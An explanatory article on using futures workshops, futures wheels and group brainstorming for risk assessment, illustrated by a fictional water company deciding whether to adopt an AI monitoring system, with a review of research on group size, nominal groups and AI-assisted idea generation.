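# Futures workshops for organisational risk assessment: group sizes, futures wheels and gamestorming

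## What a futures workshop adds to a risk assessment

In a futures workshop, a group explores several ways the future could turn out and works out what each would mean for an organisation. A facilitator runs the session without arguing for any outcome. Government departments and companies hold these workshops to set strategy or test a policy, and also, as part of a risk assessment, to find risks that their own records do not show. This kind of exploration is called foresight. It differs from forecasting, in which analysts estimate how likely particular outcomes are. A workshop is therefore mainly useful for finding risks, and its main limit is that it does not estimate how likely they are.

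In this invented example, a water company serves 600,000 customers. Its operators watch readings from reservoirs, pumps and treatment works from a control room day and night. A supplier offers an AI system that would monitor the readings and call an operator when something looked wrong, and the board must decide whether to buy it. The company's risk manager can bring 24 people together for a one-day workshop, and wants to find risks that nobody has yet written down.

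### Risk and the three steps of assessment

The vocabulary for this work comes largely from two international standards. The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, gives general guidelines for managing any type of risk in any organisation. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Risk management* (2019), or IEC 31010, is a companion standard on assessment techniques.

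ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This is broader than the everyday meaning because an effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad. The chance that the AI system spots leaks sooner than the operators do is a risk, and so is the chance that it misses them. The definition also ties every risk to an objective, so "AI failure" becomes a risk only once someone has named what it would damage, such as water quality, supply pressure or the budget.

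ISO describes a risk by its sources, the events that might occur, their consequences and their likelihood. An event can also be something expected that does not happen. This may be the most important kind of event for the water company, because a monitoring system can fail by giving no warning.

Risk assessment has three steps. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces ISO's vocabulary standard unchanged, defines each of them. Risk identification is the process of finding, recognising and describing risks, including their causes and potential consequences. In the control room, one such description might be that a storm cuts the data link to the supplier, the system receives no readings, and the operators assume from the lack of alerts that all is well.

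Risk analysis means understanding that risk and setting its level, which combines its consequences and their likelihood. Here that means estimating how often storms cut the link, how long the silence would last before anyone became suspicious, and how many homes would lose water in that time.

In risk evaluation, the organisation compares the result of the risk analysis with its existing criteria and judges whether it can accept or tolerate the risk. For example, if the board has ruled that no single fault may leave more than 5,000 homes without water overnight, the organisation checks whether the storm risk stays within that limit. Choosing a remedy, such as a second data link, is risk treatment, which comes after the assessment.

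ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 31000. ISO's project page for *Risk management* lists it as a committee draft, and the *Risk management* entry from ISS, the Serbian standards body, gives 1 March 2026 as the closing date for comments. The definitions above come from the 2018 edition and the 2022 vocabulary.

### Where group techniques fit

IEC 31010 groups its techniques by purpose. Most of those that rely on people talking or writing to one another are for eliciting views from stakeholders and experts or for identifying risk. Fault trees, Monte Carlo simulation and other calculation techniques belong to a later group, for understanding consequences and likelihood, and risk registers come last, under recording and reporting. A workshop therefore contributes mainly to risk identification, the first step of an assessment, and its results feed into the other two steps, analysis and evaluation.

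Three of the techniques for eliciting views differ mainly in when participants learn what the others think. In brainstorming, according to IEC's summaries of the techniques, people hear one another's ideas from the start, use them to prompt their own, and leave all criticism for later. IEC adds that people often use the word loosely for any group discussion. In the nominal group technique, each member first offers ideas without interacting with the others, and then the group discusses the ideas and votes in private. This technique is easily confused with the "nominal group" of psychology experiments, whose members never meet. The researchers pool their separate lists and remove the duplicates.

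In the Delphi technique, a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires individually and anonymously, and between rounds each expert sees the others' views. *The Futures Toolkit* (UK Government Office for Science, 2024) recommends a panel of about 12 to 16 and ideally three to six months. That is too long for the water company's one-day workshop, but the risk manager could run a shortened version by email beforehand and bring the results to the workshop.

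The other two techniques give a group something definite to think about. Structured what-if analysis, or SWIFT, is a facilitated workshop in which the group combines preset guidewords, such as "timing" or "amount", with questions that begin "what if?" or "how could?". In the control room, the group might use "timing" to ask what happens if an alert arrives twenty minutes late, and "amount" to ask what happens if four hundred arrive at once. In scenario analysis, the group defines a plausible future in some detail, then works through what might follow and what risks it would bring.

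A common way to build scenarios is to take two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, and describe the four combinations. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (Government Office for Science, 2025) illustrates this method. The water company could combine what happens to the supplier (it prospers, or a competitor buys it and drops the product) with how the regulator treats automated monitoring (it welcomes or restricts it).

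Futures workshops often draw their material from horizon scanning, a systematic search of information for potential threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities. Scanners look in particular for weak signals, early signs of change that look like background noise until someone connects them with other information. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's risk guidance for public bodies, updated in June 2025, recommends that boards use horizon scanning and scenario planning together to consider emerging risks. This recommendation is advisory, because only the guidance's main principles are mandatory.

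### Foresight and forecasting

According to the Government Office for Science, most forecasting models project historical trends forward. An analyst can vary the main assumptions, such as economic growth, to get high, medium and low results. But these results all rest on one fixed view of how the overall system works, and the models become less reliable over longer periods as the world moves away from that view. Foresight starts from the possibility that the system itself will change.

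The water company needs both forecasting and a futures workshop. It can forecast demand to decide how large a new reservoir should be, because it has years of meter readings and an analyst can test different assumptions about population and hot summers. Forecasting is less useful for the AI proposal, which would change the system that produced the company's data. After five years of automated monitoring, the company might employ nobody who could run the control room by hand. Trends in the current records would not reveal that risk, because everyone in those records can do the job.

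The Government Office for Science illustrates the difference between forecasting and foresight with a "cone of plausibility". The tip of the cone is the present, and a line through the middle shows what happens if current trends continue. The cone widens with distance from the present as the range of possible futures expands. A forecaster's high and low results stay fairly close to the central line, while a foresight exercise covers the rest of the cone. The office's 2025 guide calls the picture the "cone of uncertainty" and uses it to show that there are many possible futures.

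A weakness of the cone is that it gives no rule for where its edge lies. A group has to judge for itself what counts as plausible, and people tend to judge by what they have already seen. To counter this, the office advises considering some extreme outcomes, because radical shifts have happened before.

### Risks missing from the incident log

Suppose the water company's current risk register, its list of risks with their causes, ratings and owners, comes entirely from fifteen years of incident reports. It will cover burst mains, pump failures and power cuts well, because these have happened and are in the reports. It will contain nothing about the AI system, which the company has never used. A conscientious risk manager would notice that gap and fill it without a workshop, but other gaps are harder to see.

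A risk register can miss combinations of events. An incident log typically has a line for each event, and the register follows the same format. Yet *The Orange Book* warns that risks which look insignificant on their own can cause great damage when they interact with other events and conditions, and ISO's vocabulary, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, notes that any consequence can escalate through cascading and cumulative effects. A data link that drops twice a year, a night shift that the company has cut to a single operator and a week of heavy summer demand are each a nuisance, but if all three coincided one night, they could empty a service reservoir. No past report would mention this if it had never happened.

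Some risks come from outside the company. *The Orange Book* asks organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the sources. The supplier may release a faulty software update, lose its two best engineers or go bankrupt, and the company's log would not record any of this until it affected the company's own pumps.

Organisations can look beyond their own history without holding a workshop, by reading what others have recorded. The Business Continuity Institute reports in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* that the most common method of horizon scanning is the internal risk and threat assessment, with external reports and industry insights close behind, but that only just over 40% of organisations use country or industry risk registers. These registers would still leave gaps, because their compilers cannot know how a particular company staffs its night shifts.

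A workshop can add information that historical data lacks. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists four inputs to risk identification: historical data, theoretical analysis, informed and expert opinion, and the needs of interested parties. A workshop draws mainly on the last two, and it brings together people who know about different parts of the same risk. For example, an operator knows which alarms the night shift has learned to ignore, and a contracts lawyer knows how much notice the supplier must give before it withdraws the service. Neither fact would appear in an incident report, and the company needs both to see that it could lose its monitoring when its staff are out of practice at the work.

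A completed risk register should not reassure a company too much, whether or not a workshop contributed to it. The vocabulary standard defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment, which can include risks the company has not identified.

### Likelihood without measurement

A workshop of 24 people cannot produce a measured probability in a day. ISO's vocabulary separates three terms that people often use interchangeably. Frequency is the number of events in a unit of time, such as three pump failures a year. Probability is the chance of an event expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Likelihood is the broadest term and covers any chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, in figures or in words. When a breakout group, a few people working separately before they report back, rates the storm scenario "unlikely", it has given a likelihood that is acceptable under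 ISO 31000, even though it has not measured anything.

The way a workshop gathers ideas makes this worse. The Government Office for Science tells facilitators to encourage thinking that is not limited to what seems likely or acceptable. That is good advice for finding neglected risks, but the resulting ideas are not a representative sample of what will happen, so the number of sticky notes about cyberattacks does not indicate how likely one is. Votes have a similar problem. If 18 of the 24 participants mark "operators lose their skills" as a top concern, the 75% is the share of participants who are concerned, not the probability that it will happen. They may all have read the same article or heard the same director speak that morning.

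Measurements have to come from another source. The company could run the AI system alongside its operators for some months and count the faults that each one missed, or ask the supplier for the system's record with other customers. Even if the system caught all of 60 faults in a trial, and those faults were a fair sample, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a system that misses about one in twenty. The trial would also not show how well the operators could take over after five years away from the screens.

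A workshop can identify the few quantities worth measuring, and measurement can then confirm or dispel the fears raised there. Where nobody can measure, *The Orange Book* asks analysts to consider explicitly the limits of their evidence and report them to decision-makers. Reports to the board should therefore label likelihoods that are based on judgement.

### Three methods for the day

Three methods suit the water company's purpose. A futures wheel is a diagram with a change at its centre and rings of consequences around it, each ring following from the one before. Here the change is the handover of monitoring to the supplier's system. Gamestorming uses short, structured group games to open, explore and close a question. In a pre-mortem, a group assumes that a plan has already failed and lists the reasons.

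The futures wheel is one of the twelve tools in the Government Office for Science's toolkit. IEC 31010 has no separate entry for futures workshops, futures wheels or gamestorming. The closest technique it covers to the futures wheel is causal mapping, in which people draw chains of causes and consequences as a network of arrows.

The omission matters little, because including a technique in the standard is not evidence that it works. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the list is not exhaustive and that the standard makes no recommendation about how effective any technique is in given circumstances. To find out whether people identify more risks as a group in a room than at their desks, a risk manager has to look at experiments.

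## How group size changes the ideas a group produces

The experiments on this question start from the claims of Alex Osborn, the American advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in his book *Applied Imagination*. His rules told a group to produce as many ideas as possible, however wild, to combine and improve them, and to criticise none. In the 1957 edition he claimed that the average person who follows these rules thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Size, Performance, and Potential in Brainstorming Groups* (Bouchard and Hare, 1970) cites him in 1957 for a best group size of 5 to 10 people. By 1963 he preferred "about a dozen", according to *Fluency, Flexibility, and Originality as a Function of Group Size* (Renzulli, Owen and Callahan, 1974), which adds that he had no empirical evidence for this figure.

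The experiments give little support to either the group size or the group discussion that Osborn recommended. On his advice, the water company's risk manager would split the 24 participants into two groups of twelve and let them talk.

### Nominal groups as the yardstick

To test Osborn's claim, researchers need to know how many ideas the same people would have had without the group. They cannot learn this by comparing a group of four with one person alone, because four people should produce more ideas than one even if they get in each other's way. Adding up the ideas of four people who worked separately does not work either, because several of them will have had the same idea and it will be counted more than once.

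A nominal group deals with both problems, because its members work alone for as long as the real group talks, and researchers then pool their lists and remove the duplicates. Suppose four of the water company's staff write down 10, 8, 7 and 5 risks, 30 in all. "The data link fails" is on all four lists, and three other risks are each on two lists. Removing the six repeats leaves a score of 24. If four similar colleagues talk for the same time and also list 24 different risks, talking has neither raised nor lowered their score.

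Taylor, Berry and Block made the first such test in 1958. Twelve groups of four men brainstormed together on three problems, and another 48 men worked on the same problems alone, in the same order. The researchers then randomly sorted the 48 into twelve nominal groups of four. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the interacting groups, the reverse of Osborn's ratio. The interacting groups also produced markedly fewer unique ideas and scored markedly lower on three measures that weighted ideas by quality.

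*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that made this comparison. In 18 of them the nominal groups produced more ideas than the groups that talked, and in the other four the two did equally well. All four ties involved pairs, so talking may not reduce the number of ideas two people produce, although a fifth experiment with pairs favoured the nominal groups.

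The listed experiments are less clear about quality. In all six that added up the quality ratings of a group's ideas, the nominal groups scored higher, but this total rises with the number of ideas. Experiments that used the average rating, or counted only the good or original ideas, gave mixed results, sometimes within a single study.

### Why interacting groups lose ideas

Researchers had three explanations for the loss. Free riding means people leave the work to others when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when their own contribution seems unnecessary. Fear of evaluation means people hold back ideas because of what the others might think, even if the rules forbid criticism. Production blocking is the loss that occurs because only one person can speak at a time. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments in Tübingen, West Germany, to distinguish between them.

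The experiment on free riding used 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17, who had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Half worked alone and half in groups of four. The experimenters told some boys that they would compare each person's output with someone else's, and others that only the combined output of four people would count. If free riding explained the loss, the groups should have caught up once each boy knew his own ideas counted.

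Interacting groups produced fewer ideas than nominal groups, whose members worked alone. Interacting groups averaged 32 ideas under individual assessment and 24 under collective assessment, while nominal groups averaged 84 and 65. Individual assessment raised output in both settings, but it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores, while whether the boys worked alone or together accounted for 83%. Nominal groups also had more good ideas, meaning ideas with the top mark for either originality or feasibility and at least the second mark for the other. They averaged 13.3 and 5.7 good ideas, against 3 and 2 for the interacting groups. The average quality of an idea hardly differed, so the nominal groups benefited mostly from having more ideas to choose from.

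To study fear of evaluation, Diehl and Stroebe had 36 psychology students brainstorm alone. Some worked unobserved, while others were told either that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas or that psychology classes would watch them on video. Averaged over four topics, the unobserved students produced about 47 ideas and those in either observed condition about 26, so fear of evaluation can apparently cut output nearly in half. Diehl and Stroebe had expected a stronger effect for politically awkward topics, but did not find one.

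That experiment involved only people working alone, so it could not show whether fear explains the loss in groups. In their next experiment, Diehl and Stroebe recruited 64 students and varied three factors at once: working alone or together, individual or collective assessment, and threat of evaluation or none. They reasoned that members of a group already fear one another's judgement, so an outside threat should reduce output more among people working alone. The results leaned that way, but not significantly. With only two groups of four in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The gap between working alone and working together was large, with even the worst nominal condition producing more ideas (66) than the best interacting one (52.5).

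The last experiment tested production blocking directly. Diehl and Stroebe could not remove turn-taking from a conversation, so they imposed it on people who worked apart. They put 60 students into groups of four and asked how Germany could reduce unemployment. In three of the five conditions, each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and a display of four lights, one for each member. A member's light came on when they spoke and went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. Some students could speak only when every light was off, and others could ignore the lights.

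| How the four people worked | Had to wait for silence | Could hear the others | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Alone, without lights | No | No | 106.0 |

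Having to wait cut students' output roughly in half, even when they could not hear anyone and no one could hear them. Distraction from listening to colleagues, or fear of what they think, cannot explain that drop. The differences among the three waiting conditions were not significant.

The reason waiting does so much harm is less obvious. The groups did not run out of time, because talk filled only 73% of it, and in the schoolboys' experiment the groups had voiced more than 90% of their ideas within 10 to 12 of the 15 minutes. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, and so do not develop new ones. They also raised the possibility that people in a group feel free to relax and let others talk. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, reports that later experiments showed that blocking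 interferes with the thinking itself.

Mullen, Johnson and Salas came to a different view in their 1991 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. They confirmed that interacting groups generally produce fewer and poorer ideas than nominal ones. The loss was larger when an experimenter stayed in the room, when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down, and when researchers compared the groups with people who had been truly alone rather than with people working separately in each other's company. They concluded that the pressure of other people's presence explained this pattern best, that procedural causes such as turn-taking explained it only marginally, and that free riding did not fit it.

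Diehl and Stroebe have the more direct evidence about the cause, because they switched the waiting on and off while keeping the rest of the set-up similar, but they tested only three groups for each row of the table above. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992) supports them with a larger experiment, in which 171 psychology students worked in groups of three. Groups with little blocking produced significantly more ideas, while evaluation by outsiders had no significant effect. A facilitator does not need to settle the dispute, because silent writing removes the waiting and also some of the exposure.

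### What happens as groups grow

The output of a nominal group rises predictably with size. Suppose each person independently has the same chance, p, of thinking of a particular risk in the time allowed. The chance that at least one of n people thinks of it is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a risk would occur to one person in ten, four people have a 34% chance of finding it, twelve have 72% and 24 have 92%. If it would occur to every second person, four people have a 94% chance. Adding people therefore brings in mostly rarer ideas, along with many repeats of common ones.

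Because of this repetition, Bouchard and Hare expected interacting groups to catch up with nominal ones as both grew. They compared groups of five, seven and nine. Larger groups of both kinds produced more ideas, but the gap between the two kinds widened. Production blocking would cause this, since each person waits longer to speak in a larger group. Diehl and Stroebe point out that free riding would too, because it is easier to hide among nine people than among five. Mullen and his co-authors also found larger losses in larger groups.

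Renzulli and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, assigning 163 college students to work alone or in groups of three, six or twelve. The students called out ideas while two recorders wrote them down. One task was to list the consequences if everyone in the world shrank to twelve inches tall, which is much like building a futures wheel. Larger groups generally produced more ideas in total but fewer per person. Groups of three did about as well in total as groups of six, and groups of twelve covered no more categories of ideas than groups of six. The researchers made no comparison with nominal groups, so the larger groups' higher totals show only that more people have more ideas.

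Bouchard and Hare's larger groups produced more ideas in total than their smaller ones, but fell further behind the same number of people working alone. Popular accounts sometimes get this wrong. The blog post *What's the optimal size of a creative brainstorming group?* quotes Susan Cain's claim in *Quiet* that groups of nine generate fewer and poorer ideas than groups of six. The water company would probably hear more risks from one group of twelve than from one group of four, and more still from the same twelve people in three separate groups.

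### Where the figure of 4.6 comes from

Advice on team size often includes an ideal of 4.6 people. The figure comes from a 1970 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Hackman and Neil Vidmar gave several tasks to groups of two to seven people. Group size had little effect on performance but a large effect on members' satisfaction.

Fortune's *The power of number 4.6* reports that, after the tasks, the two researchers asked participants how strongly they agreed with two statements, that their group was too small for the task and that it was too large. As groups grow, agreement with the first statement falls and agreement with the second rises, and the two balance at 4.6 members. The researchers did not measure a peak in output at that size, although Fortune calls it the optimum.

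The magazine also credits the psychologist Ivan Steiner with showing, in 1972, that team productivity peaks at about five. Steiner argued that each new member adds to what a group could achieve, but also adds losses, because people become less motivated and harder to coordinate. Productivity peaks when the losses begin to grow faster than the potential, and that point depends on the task. In Wharton Magazine's *Is Your Team Too Big?*, the Wharton management researcher Jennifer Mueller gives the example of cleaning a stadium, where thirty janitors will always finish sooner than five.

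Mueller also studied 238 workers in 26 teams of three to twenty people and found that individuals in the larger teams performed worse. She attributed this less to coordination than to the quality of the relationships between members. Because these project teams worked together over time, the finding provides little evidence about strangers from different departments who meet for one morning. Satisfaction still matters to a facilitator, who may want the same busy engineers to come back next year.

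### Writing and typing instead of speaking

If waiting to speak causes most of the loss, groups should lose fewer ideas when everyone can contribute at once. Diehl and Stroebe cite an early hint of this from 1974, when groups of three produced more ideas when members wrote them down individually than when they dictated them to a recorder. Computers made it possible to test this with larger groups. In electronic brainstorming, participants type at the same time and can read each other's ideas, often without names attached.

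*Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming* (Dennis and Williams, 2008), a meta-analysis of 21 published articles, describes the gains and losses from brainstorming by computer. Typing removes production blocking, and anonymity reduces fear of evaluation. But many people type more slowly than they speak, and reading other people's ideas can interrupt a participant's train of thought. Participants may also benefit from what Dennis and Williams call synergy, when seeing another person's idea prompts one they would not otherwise have had. Larger groups should have more to gain from synergy, because each member has more ideas to read.

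Results from large groups fit this account. *An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Group Size* (Dennis, Valacich and Nunamaker, 1990) compared typing groups of three, nine and eighteen. The larger groups produced more and better ideas, and their members were more satisfied. Hackman and Vidmar found the opposite for satisfaction in groups that talked. *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size* (Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues, 1992) compared typing groups with speaking groups in two experiments, one with 120 students in groups of two, four and six, and another with 144 people in groups of six and twelve.

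Nominal groups also outperform groups that talk, though, so the harder question is whether people who read each other's ideas do better than the same number who never see them. Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, concluded that small groups would do at least as well working as nominal groups. For groups of nine or more, they claimed a clear advantage over both nominal groups and talking groups, based partly on the 1992 experiments. Their critics replied in the same journal, in *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* (1999), that neither theory nor data had established any advantage over nominal groups, even at that size.

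Both sides agreed that reading one another's ideas does not increase the number of ideas a small group produces. They disagreed about groups of nine or more, which include the water company's group of 24. Written or typed contributions are a safe choice for the risk manager whichever side was right, because they avoid the loss of ideas that comes from talking. If Dennis and Valacich were right, showing people one another's ideas would increase the number further.

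### Better ideas and choosing among them

After studying blocking, researchers turned to the quality of ideas. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* reports that people had more original ideas when they explored a category of ideas deeply. This is a reason for the water company to spend twenty minutes on ways alerts could fail before moving on to contracts.

The other finding is that participants asked to pick their best ideas preferred feasible ones to original ones. The experiments were about creative solutions, for which feasibility is a virtue, so the result may not carry over fully to risks. But a similar habit in a risk workshop could lead a company to overlook risks that someone had already raised. A group that favours plausible, familiar ideas will vote for burst mains and drop the unusual suggestion that operators might forget how to run the works by hand.

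Experimenters can measure the two kinds of loss separately. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment with 148 teams, counted the distinct ideas in members' personal drafts at the end of a search stage, then measured the share of those ideas that reappeared in the team's final submission. A risk manager can do the same by keeping every participant's original notes and comparing them with the risks that reach the final list.

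### From students to experts

Organisations have mostly kept brainstorming in groups despite the experiments. Byron, who has written about why the practice remains popular, describes group sessions as the default everywhere from parish councils to large corporations. Managers can reasonably reply that the experiments mostly used students, who spent about 15 minutes on questions they had no stake in and no special knowledge of.

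*The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963) tested 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, now 3M. Each person brainstormed some problems alone and comparable problems in a group of four. The nominal groups again produced more ideas. Cain reports that this happened with 23 of the 24 groups, and that the ideas people had alone were at least as good. Industry experience evidently does not prevent people from producing fewer ideas when they brainstorm together.

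Experts also differ from students in that each knows things the others do not. *The effects of numerical and logical group size on computer-mediated idea generation* (1995) tested this with groups of five to ten people who communicated by typing. The experimenters gave every member all the relevant information in some groups and a different part of it in others. As groups grew, contributions per person fell when everyone had the same information but rose when members had different information.

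The result applies to the water company, because an operator who knows which alarms the night shift ignores and a lawyer who knows the notice period resemble the second kind of group. It also shows a problem with applying the formula for nominal groups too simply to experts. The formula gives everyone the same chance of thinking of a given risk, but the chance that anyone except an operator thinks of the ignored alarms may be close to zero, so adding one operator would help far more than adding twenty engineers. However, the participants in that experiment typed, so nobody had to wait. A group of specialists who talk could still lose some of the benefit of their variety through blocking.

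Some features of a real workplace could suppress ideas more than laboratory conditions do. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson, who told the members of some groups that everyone else had experience of such sessions. Those groups produced the fewest ideas, and their members said they felt inhibited. In a company workshop the other participants really are experts, and one of them may write the others' appraisals. The students in Tübingen were affected by fear of judges they would probably never meet, and an operator who questions the board's favourite project in front of the operations director has more to lose than they did.

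Counts of ideas also don't measure how well a group combines them, which is part of the purpose of a risk workshop. Diehl and Stroebe's raters scored single suggestions, but some of the water company's worst risks are combinations, such as a dropped data link on a night with one operator and heavy demand. If three people each know one of those facts, a pooled list will contain three minor problems that somebody still has to connect. That is a reason for a group to meet, but not a reason to generate ideas aloud. Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas individually first, then discuss and evaluate them as a group.

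### Language models as idea generators

Since 2022, companies have also been able to get ideas from language models, and several experiments have compared people and teams with and without them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises one by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in which 776 staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked alone or in teams, with or without AI. Individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it. Teams with AI worked 12.7% faster and wrote solutions that were more than 500 words longer, though longer solutions are not necessarily better.

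One employee with an AI model could therefore stand in for a small team on a task such as product development. In the same experiment, however, AI made the ideas of research and commercial staff alike, whereas without it research staff had proposed mainly technical ideas and commercial staff mainly commercial ones. This may help someone working alone, because a chemist who also thinks about customers considers a wider range of ideas. But a risk manager who invites an operator and a lawyer wants their lists to differ, because the more the lists overlap, the fewer risks the pooled list contains.

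Ideas generated by the models themselves also resemble one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared people's ideas with those of AI systems in five datasets from four studies. It converted each idea into a string of numbers, with similar strings for ideas with similar meanings, and measured how alike the strings were on average. The AI ideas were more alike in all five datasets, by a margin that ranged from small (about 0.4 standard deviations) to very large (5.5). They were also less varied in all 32 comparisons that used other measures. The systems were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are well behind the models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed.

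Asking one model for ideas 24 times cannot replace asking 24 people, because the formula for nominal groups assumes independent thinking and repeated answers from one system are far from independent. Having several models talk to each other does not solve the problem either. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how groups of language models lose variety when they generate ideas together, and compares this to how people's estimates converge once they can see one another's.

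An AI model's ideas can also outnumber those of the people using it. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), participants worked with a generative AI system over several rounds. Their own ideas made up 26% of the total in one round and 32% in the next. The extra ideas are useful if the company only wants a longer list, but less so if it has brought people together for knowledge that no model has, such as what the night shift does when the alarms go off.

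*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) proposes a procedure that combines a generative AI model with lessons from human groups. Participants first use the model privately to generate and develop ideas, then submit them to an anonymous pool. The model removes signs of authorship, groups near-duplicates and keeps unusual features. Discussion starts only when the pool is complete. This removes the wait to speak, reduces the fear of evaluation and prevents senior people from steering the group at the start.

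The proposal has a weakness, given the results on variety. If 24 people start by consulting the same model, they will probably submit more similar lists than if they had started with a blank sheet. The water company could instead have participants write down their own risks before anyone opens the model, then ask it what they have missed. The risk manager could mark which risks came from people and which from the model to see how much each contributed.

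## Planning the session: question, participants and numbers

The experiments support using small groups whose members write before they talk. The water company's risk manager still has to decide what the workshop should ask, whom to invite, and how to group them and divide up the day. Most advice on these choices comes from guides by government foresight units, though a few experiments on discussion are also relevant.

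### The scoping question

The scoping question sets out what the workshop will explore. The Government Office for Science advises organisers to get agreement on it at the start and use it to frame every exercise. Organisers need to decide the question's breadth, its time horizon, and whether the workshop will feed into a wider process or has to cover the whole subject.

The office shows how the breadth of a project can vary with the example of one that could look at the future of the car, of transport or of mobility. A project limited to the car would probably miss wider changes in how people get around, but the scope also has to be narrow enough to manage.

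A workable question for the water company would be "Over the next ten years, how could an outside supplier's AI monitoring change our ability to keep 600,000 customers supplied with safe water?" The question "Will the supplier's system spot pump faults as reliably as our operators?" is too narrow, because a trial can answer it better than a workshop can and it leaves out what might happen once the company depends on the system. "What is the future of water supply?" is too wide, because the groups could spend the day on drought and household bills and never discuss the control room.

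The statement at the centre of a futures wheel should be narrower still. Bengston writes in *The Futures Wheel*, a guide for natural resource planners, that the method works best on well-defined changes. A narrow change typically yields about five first-order consequences, and a broad one 15 to 20 or more. Each entry leads to about five more, so a wheel that starts with five consequences has about 125 in its third ring, and one that starts with 20 has about 500. Bengston recommends that the organisers define the centre before the session and summarise it, with its main assumptions, on a page or less. The water company's page might say which readings the system monitors, whom it calls at night and how long the contract lasts.

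The Government Office for Science suggests looking 10, 20 or more years ahead. A one-year horizon would miss the risk that operators lose their skills, which takes years to appear. Over thirty years, so much else would change that the groups could not tell which effects came from the decision. A ten-year horizon covers the end of a first contract and the departure of many operators who have run the works by hand. It also fits *Futures Wheels* (2024), a worksheet from the same office, which places first-order effects within a year, second-order effects at two to five years and third-order effects at five to fifteen years or later.

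The workshop feeds into a risk assessment, and the board decides whether to buy the system. The invitation should say so, or the groups may spend the day arguing about the purchase.

The risk manager can test a draft question in a few interviews. The Government Office for Science describes an interview technique called Seven Questions, which Shell pioneered for its scenario planning. In an hour-long interview, people answer open questions, such as what they would ask a time traveller who knew the outcome and how the initiative could go wrong. Interviewers may quote the answers but not name the speaker. Themes start to appear after four or five interviews, and the first 12 to 15 inside an organisation usually uncover most of the strategic issues. Even five interviews, including one with a night-shift operator, would show whether the question made sense to the people who have to answer it.

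### Who should attend

Decision makers should take part in the workshop. The Government Office for Science says futures work has an effect when they are involved throughout, rather than only receiving a final report. At the water company, the decision makers to include are the operations director and others who will advise the board.

Specialists supply the detail, and Bengston says that a wheel on a technical subject needs them, but that non-specialists and other stakeholders should also take part. Muench, Asikainen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore the futures*, a guide from the European Commission's research service, call subject knowledge helpful but not essential. This may be true of a general exploration, but the water company could not do without its operators.

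Organisers most easily forget the people a decision affects. One public body took its scenarios for the future of the internet to farmers, pensioners in a care home, patients at a pain clinic and schoolchildren, and used their reactions in its final report. The Government Office for Science, which gives this example, also suggests asking someone to represent animals, plants or part of the natural world. The water company could ask one participant to speak for the river that receives the treatment works' overflow. The office warns that public engagement takes a lot of time and money, and advises organisers to be clear about what each person's view will add.

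The supplier is a harder case, because its staff know the system best but have a contract to win. They could explain the system at the start, answer questions and leave before the groups begin work. Operators will find it easier to doubt the product once the supplier's staff have gone.

The risk manager could fill the 24 places with four people from each of six categories: control-room operators, including some who work nights; maintenance and water-quality engineers; IT and security staff; contracts, finance and regulatory staff; managers with a say in the decision; and outsiders. The outsiders might be a hospital's facilities manager, a customer who relies on home dialysis, the speaker for the river, and someone from a utility that has already automated its control room.

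### Whether diverse groups do better

Nearly all the guides recommend a mixed group. One of Bengston's core principles, for which he cites the social scientist Scott Page, is that a diverse team can investigate a complex problem better than the best individual experts. Page and Lu Hong made a related argument with a mathematical model in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

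In the model, each problem solver has its own way of representing a problem and searching for solutions. When one gets stuck, the next continues from that point. The best performers in a large pool tend to use similar procedures and so get stuck in the same places. A team picked at random can outperform a team of these top performers because its members get stuck in different places.

Critics object that the result comes from the assumptions. The mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls the arguments "fundamentally flawed". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points to assumptions that have nothing to do with diversity or ability, such as allowing clones. If the pool holds many copies of each solver, the top performers can all be copies of the same one, and a team of identical solvers does no better than a single member. The paper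 also finds that ability matters much more than diversity under more realistic assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reran the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show whether or when it does.

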